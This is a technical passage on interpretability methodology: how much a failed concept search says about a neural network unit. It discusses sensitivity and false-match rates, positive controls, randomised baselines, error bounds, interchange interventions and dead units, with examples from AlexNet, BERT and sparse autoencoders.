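Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that a unit responds to something people can name. The *sensitivity* $s$ is the probability that the search finds a match if the unit does respond to such a thing. The *false-match rate* $f$ is the probability that the search reports a match if the unit does not. After a failed search, the probability that the unit is interpretable in this sense is

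$$P(\text{interpretable} \mid \text{no match}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

In terms of odds, the failure multiplies the odds that the unit is interpretable by

$$\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

A ratio near 0 makes the failure strong evidence against the unit, and a ratio near 1 makes it almost worthless.

As a rough illustration, we can use numbers from the human evaluation of network dissection on an AlexNet. We take $\pi$ to be the share of units that raters found interpretable, and $s$ to be the share of positive votes for the automatic labels. Nobody measured $f$, so we assume it is 0.05.

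| | conv1 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 |
| Interpretable according to raters | 57 (0.59) | 194 (0.76) |
| Sensitivity $s$ | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Interpretable units that the search misses | 36 | 56 |
| Other units without a match | 37 | 59 |
| Probability that an unmatched unit is interpretable | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Factor by which the failure multiplies the odds | 0.66 | 0.31 |

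On these assumptions, a researcher who dismissed every unmatched unit in either layer would be wrong about half of them. A failed search lowers the odds that a conv5 unit is interpretable by more than two-thirds, but most units in that layer are interpretable. It lowers the odds for a conv1 unit by only a third, and the resulting probability is low mainly because fewer conv1 units are interpretable.

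The search would need a sensitivity of about 98% to bring the probability for a conv5 unit down to 5%. The false-match rate matters less as long as it is small. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.3 increases the conv5 result only from 0.49 to 0.56. But if the false-match rate $f$ equals the sensitivity $s$, the ratio is 1 and the search provides no information, however often it succeeds.

The ratings are an imperfect substitute for a measured sensitivity because raters judged the labels without regard to the cut-off. A unit with a good label could still fall below it with a score of 0.03, and one with a poor label could pass with 0.05. Raters also rejected some of the phrases that people had written, so even a perfect search might not have won every vote. To correct for this, we could divide the votes for the automatic labels by the votes for the human phrases, which would raise $s$ to 0.45 in conv1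 and 0.78 in conv5 and lower the two probabilities to 0.46 and 0.42. The prior is also uncertain, because people may have missed patterns in the units they rejected.

The formula also treats a score of 0.039 as the same failure as a score of 0.001, although near misses are probably more common among interpretable units. A better calculation would compare how often interpretable and uninterpretable units get the observed score.

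Several failed searches are stronger evidence than one only if they can fail for different reasons. Three independent failed searches with the conv5 figures would lower the probability from 0.76 to 0.08. If all three used the same annotation set and it lacked the right concept, the last two would add no evidence.

### Measuring sensitivity with positive controls

Chemists check a test by running it on a sample known to contain the substance it should detect. Interpretability researchers can do the same with a *positive control*, a unit whose meaning they know in advance. The output units of a classifier are the easiest choice, because training pushes each to respond to one class.

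Oikarinen and colleagues compared measures of fit on such units, and the average for correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.66 when they computed it on a sample of half top inputs and half random ones. Many explanation scores for language models rely on this kind of sample, so a description's low rank on such a score may partly reflect the choice of test inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues also advise testing a description on data that wasn't used to find it.

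Those averages measure how well correct descriptions rank above wrong ones. Measuring sensitivity requires running the whole search, including the cut-off, and counting how many controls receive a correct label. Bykov and colleagues nearly did this, but they counted correct labels without applying a cut-off. In their comparison, network dissection gave the right class for 19.2% of one network's output neurons. With a sensitivity that low, a failed search would lower a probability of 0.76 only to 0.73.

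The number of controls limits how much sensitivity a researcher can claim. If a search finds all $n$ of its controls, its sensitivity is at least $0.05^{1/n}$, with 95% confidence. Finding 20 out of 20 therefore supports a claim of only 86% sensitivity. Reaching the 98% needed for conv5 would take about 186 controls with no misses.

Testing a search on output units probably makes it look better than it is, because output units are trained to match named classes and hidden units are not. (Network dissection is an exception, since its maps suit hidden convolutional units better than output units.) Researchers could build harder controls from the output units. Adding the outputs for "dog" and "staircase" produces a unit known to respond to both. Mixing many outputs at random produces units that only a search over directions could untangle. Deleting "dog" from the annotation set and then testing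 the dog unit shows what the search does when the right word is missing.

Researchers can also plant features in artificial data, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave the autoencoders favourable conditions, including the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. In the more realistic of their two settings, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. A feature counted as found if one of the autoencoder's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The best of four designs, TopK, found 43% of the features.

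A single figure for sensitivity would be misleading because the autoencoders found mostly common features. The same method could have a sensitivity near 1 for common features and near 0 for rare ones. The controls should therefore resemble the units under study in how often they are active, which layer they are in, and whether they respond to objects or textures. Such controls are easy to create with artificial data, but real networks may combine their features in ways that the artificial data do not reproduce.

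### Measuring false matches with random baselines

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, but it had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should run their methods on systems known to lack what they are looking for.

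The proposed test computes a statistic $T_{obs}$, such as a unit's best score, on the real network. It then repeats the entire analysis on $B$ randomised versions and counts how many do at least as well:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{obs}\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a unit's best IoU is 0.03. A researcher shuffles its activation maps among the images 100 times, repeats the search over all 1,197 concepts each time, and never gets a score that high. The p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The unit fails the 0.04 cut-off, but its activity is very probably related to the content of the images.

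Testing every unit in a layer raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. Among 256 units with random activity, two or three would reach a p-value of 0.01 by chance. The usual correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0002 here. Reaching a p-value that low requires at least 5,119 shuffles per unit.

Each kind of randomisation removes something different, so a researcher has to choose one that suits the claim.

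| Baseline | What it removes | What a higher score on the real unit supports |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's activations, shuffled among inputs | Any link between the unit and the content of the inputs | The unit responds regularly to something related to the description |
| Random mixtures of the layer's units | The special status of single units | The concept fits this unit better than an arbitrary direction |
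| The same architecture with random weights | Everything the network learned | Training produced the match, or improved it |
| Random noise in place of the usual inputs | The content of the inputs | The score depends on that content |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It describes an experiment in which linear probes were trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes trained on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already present in the word vectors at the network's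 input and remains after passing through random layers.

The noise baseline is the most relevant one for the claim of *no regular response*. Heap and colleagues, who found similar explanation scores for trained and random networks, also tested a trained network after replacing each word's usual vector with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared. Words then had no consistent effect on the network, and explanation scores fell almost to chance. The scores can therefore be used to distinguish regular responses to text from irregular ones. A unit that scored no better than this control would be a better candidate for *no regular response* than one that only scored below a cut-off.

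Features from the random networks also tended to respond to a single token or a few tokens, whereas features from the trained network depended less on particular tokens in later layers. An explanation like "activates on the word 'stop'" is easy to write and test. A feature that tracks something more abstract may score lower because training made it more complex.

Some popular tests barely separate learned features from partly random ones. Korznikov and colleagues kept some autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.69, against 0.72 for normal ones, on how well single features identified known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's behaviour. These scores are not success rates, so they do not give $s$ and $f$ directly. But if a method succeeds on random features almost as often as on real ones, $f$ is close to $s$, and both its successes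 and its failures are weak evidence.

### How precise a low score is

A score computed on a sample of inputs is an estimate of the score on all inputs of that kind. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat neuron identification as machine learning in reverse, because it is a search for a human label that fits part of a network rather than for a network that fits a human label. This lets them use error bounds from learning theory.

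For IoU, let $n$ be the number of independent inputs on which the unit or the concept is present, and let $K$ be the number of concepts in the search. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true score of every concept is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its measured score. The best true score in the list is therefore at most the best measured score plus $r$. A claim that no concept on the list reaches 0.04, on this kind of data in general, needs that sum to be below 0.04. Statisticians call this reasoning an *equivalence test*. It assumes that an effect large enough to matter exists, and rejects the assumption only if the data rule it out.

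The bound is tight only with a lot of data. With 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, $n$ must be about 54,000 to bring $r$ down to 0.01. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the number of images is a better guide to $n$ than the number of pixels. If the unit or the concept is present in 1,250 images, $r$ is about 0.066, which is larger than the cut-off.

The bound allows for the worst case, and errors are usually smaller for scores near zero. With the same 1,250 images, a score of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.005, which puts it only about two standard errors below the cut-off. That is a small margin for ruling out every one of more than a thousand concepts.

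Rare concepts are a bigger problem for AUC, whose error bound grows as the concept gets rarer. In a set of 50,000 images, the bound for a single concept is 0.02 if the concept appears in 5,000 images, but 0.19 if it appears in 50.

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to test how stable a label is. Their method resamples the probe dataset to make new versions, repeats the search on each, and returns a set of concepts with a guaranteed probability of containing the best one. If a low-scoring unit gets the same label in nearly every repetition, it probably has a weak but real link to that concept. If its label keeps changing, the unit may respond to a pattern that the concept list cannot express, but there are other possible explanations. Resampling cannot add inputs that the original dataset lacked, so it would not have revealed that a "tent" unit responds to buses.

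### What each claim needs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between measurement and claim as one of the main ways interpretability research goes wrong. Its example is a researcher who shows that a concept can be read from a layer and reports that the network computes it. Reporting that a neuron has no role because a search found no match is a similar mistake. The table shows what would support or refute each of the four claims.

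| Claim | Supporting evidence | Refuting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No match | A low score with its error range, on new inputs of the same kind, with the list, measure and cut-off stated | A listed concept that passes on new inputs |
| No nameable concept | Failed searches with several vocabularies and probe datasets, over the full range of activations, using formulas and free descriptions as well as single words, with sensitivity measured on similar controls | A description people can apply without seeing the unit, and which predicts its activity on new inputs |
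| No regular response | Predictions no better than for shuffled activations, from both people and trained models, or proof that the unit is constant | Any method that predicts the unit's variation on new inputs better than this baseline |
| No role | No effect from changing the unit alone or in groups, at several realistic values, over varied and rare inputs, or proof that nothing later depends on it | A repeatable change in the output from a realistic change to the unit |

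A search over directions tests whether the layer represents a concept that no single unit matches. If a direction matches "dog" and later layers use it, a unit with a large weight in that direction helps to represent dogs. The unit may still match no concept on its own, so the claim of *no nameable concept* could be true of it, but "meaningless" would be a poor description.

Untrained networks and repeated training runs help show where a pattern comes from. Zhou and colleagues trained the same AlexNet from several random starting points and found similar numbers of detectors each time. This supports conclusions about how many units match concepts in that kind of network, but not about any particular unit. To study a particular unit, a researcher could look in the other runs for a counterpart, a unit whose activity correlates with the first one's on the same images. Zhou and colleagues cite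 earlier work that found counterparts for many units. If a low-scoring unit had a close counterpart in each of ten runs, but not in untrained networks, it would be hard to dismiss as an accident of its starting weights. Finding no counterpart would be weaker evidence, because another run might spread the same information over several units.

### Switching a unit on as well as off

Ablation can miss a unit's role if another unit does the same job, as with the two units that each detect dogs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses a similar case, in which units $A$ and $B$ each copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting only one unit to 0 never changes the output.

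This leaves three explanations that fit equally well: the network works through $A$, through $B$, or through both. The problem is *non-identifiable*, meaning the evidence does not single out one explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, since $A$ alone and $B$ alone are equally simple.

Forcing a unit on shows whether the network uses it. If $X$ is 0 and a researcher sets $A$ to 1, the output changes to 1, which could not happen if the network worked through $B$ alone. Doing the same with $B$ shows that $B$ has a role too. The value 1 is realistic because $A$ takes it whenever $X$ is 1. Copying a unit's value from one input to another in this way is called an *interchange intervention*.

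In this example, the researcher knows which changes will separate the explanations. In a large network, a backup unit may become active only in certain contexts, and finding the right intervention is an unsolved problem. A failure to find any effect is therefore another null result, and how much it proves depends on how sensitive the tests are. Researchers can measure that sensitivity by planting a pair of redundant units and checking whether their tests detect both.

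*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a well-known neuron that tracked sentiment in a text network. Later work found that removing it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. The network might not have used the neuron, or other units might have carried the same information. Removing the neuron alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. It might help to remove it together with other units that track sentiment, or to force it to a positive value on a negative review.

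### Dead units

A dead unit is the clearest case in which all four claims are true. It always outputs zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Other units then have nothing to compensate for, so redundancy cannot be hiding a role.

A unit's weights and bias are sometimes enough to prove that it is dead, meaning it can never activate. Before the ReLU, a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every other input is 0. For weights of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5 and a bias of −0.6, the maximum is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is negative, so the unit is dead. In deeper layers, the inputs can rarely all take their extreme values at once, so this calculation misses many dead units, but any unit it identifies as dead really is.

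Observation alone gives a weaker result. If a unit stays at zero on 50,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that it activates on fewer than about one in 16,700 inputs of that kind. It may still activate on other inputs, as many seemingly dead features did when Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed prompts for them, so being dead on one dataset doesn't support a claim about the unit's role on every input.

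Forcing a dead unit to a high value may change the output if its outgoing weights are not zero, but this doesn't show that the unit has a role, since the network never produces that value. An intervention should therefore use values that the unit actually takes.

### "Every unit has some description"

One might object that the search for uninterpretable units is confused. A unit is a fixed function of the input, so some description must fit it perfectly, such as a list of its activation on every image in the probe dataset or the complete set of weights that lead from the pixels to the unit.

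The list fails as an interpretation because it gives no prediction for a new image. The weights predict every activation exactly, but they fail because they may run to millions of numbers, and nobody could apply them without a computer. A useful description must therefore be short and predict the unit's activity on new inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, which gives a rough idea of how short the description should be.

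Both conditions also guard against long formulas that fit noise. This risk grows quickly with length: with about 1,200 concepts and three ways of adding another, there are roughly $1200 \times 3600^{L-1}$ formulas of $L$ concepts. The table shows how many independent inputs Yan and colleagues' bound requires to guarantee an error below 0.01 at 95% confidence, counting only inputs where the unit or the formula is present.

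| Concepts in the formula | Number of possible formulas | Inputs required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 54,000 |
| 3 | 16 billion | 136,000 |
| 10 | about $10^{35}$ | 422,000 |

The amount of data needed grows in proportion to the formula's length, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of possible formulas. A ten-concept formula can therefore still be tested, but it needs about eight times as much data as a single word for the same guarantee. Researchers with less data can choose the formula on one set of images and score only that formula on another, where a chance fit to the first set won't raise its score.

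These limits make the objection much weaker. The claim "No description of up to three concepts predicts this unit well" can be false, and it is false for many units. Its truth still depends on the chosen length, vocabulary and required accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts such choices as long as researchers report them as assumptions.

La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal search can even prove such a claim about the formulas it covers, for a given dataset and list of concepts.

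### "Nobody has found the concept yet"

The opposite objection is that no finite number of failed searches can refute the claim that a low-scoring unit matches some concept. Whenever a search fails, defenders of the claim can say that nobody has thought of the right concept yet. A single good description would refute the contrary claim, that the unit matches *no nameable concept*, but no search can prove it outright.

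Researchers should decide beforehand which searches would count, because dismissing every failure afterwards in effect sets the sensitivity to zero each time. Positive controls prevent this by establishing the sensitivity before anyone sees the result. If a search finds 98% of comparable controls and then fails on the unit, anyone who thinks the unit is meaningful must accept that this is now less likely or explain how the unit differs from the controls. An explanation such as "it responds to a texture, and all the controls were objects" is reasonable because it suggests another test.

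Leavitt and Morcos make a broader case for such tests. They argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and that its claims often predict nothing that could turn out to be false. They show how to improve a claim in steps:

1. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of the network's function. This predicts nothing definite, because nobody has said what "foundation" means.
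2. If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. This could be false, but some selective neurons may exist by chance or without any importance.
3. If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy. This names an experiment and its expected result.
4. Removing neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, should lower accuracy on inputs that contain the feature, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single units.

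The last version is much better than the others because it tests two explanations against each other. Even so, redundant units could break the predicted proportion even if the network uses all of them, and removing a direction may do more damage just because it removes more of the layer's activity. Removing random directions of the same size would be a fair comparison.

The claim that a unit is uninterpretable can be made more specific in the same steps. "Unit 12 is meaningless" predicts nothing definite. "Unit 12 matches no concept in Broden" is testable but gives little evidence about other concepts. A stronger version, invented here as an example, makes three predictions. First, no description of up to three concepts, taken from Broden or proposed by a language model, will reach a correlation of 0.1 with unit 12 on 20,000 new images. Second, the same search will find at least 196 of 200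 controls from the same layer, including mixtures and textures. Third, people who have studied the unit's images will do no better than guessing when they try to pick out the one image that does not activate it.

Any of these predictions could fail, and each failure would mean something different. A description that reached 0.1 would refute the claim about concepts. Too many missed controls would show that the search was too weak to support a conclusion. If people reliably picked out the odd image but could not explain how, the unit would have a regular response that nobody had yet put into words. None of the predictions concerns the unit's role, which would need its own test. For example, researchers could remove the unit, both alone and together with the units most similar to it, and check whether any class loses more accuracy than a set limit.
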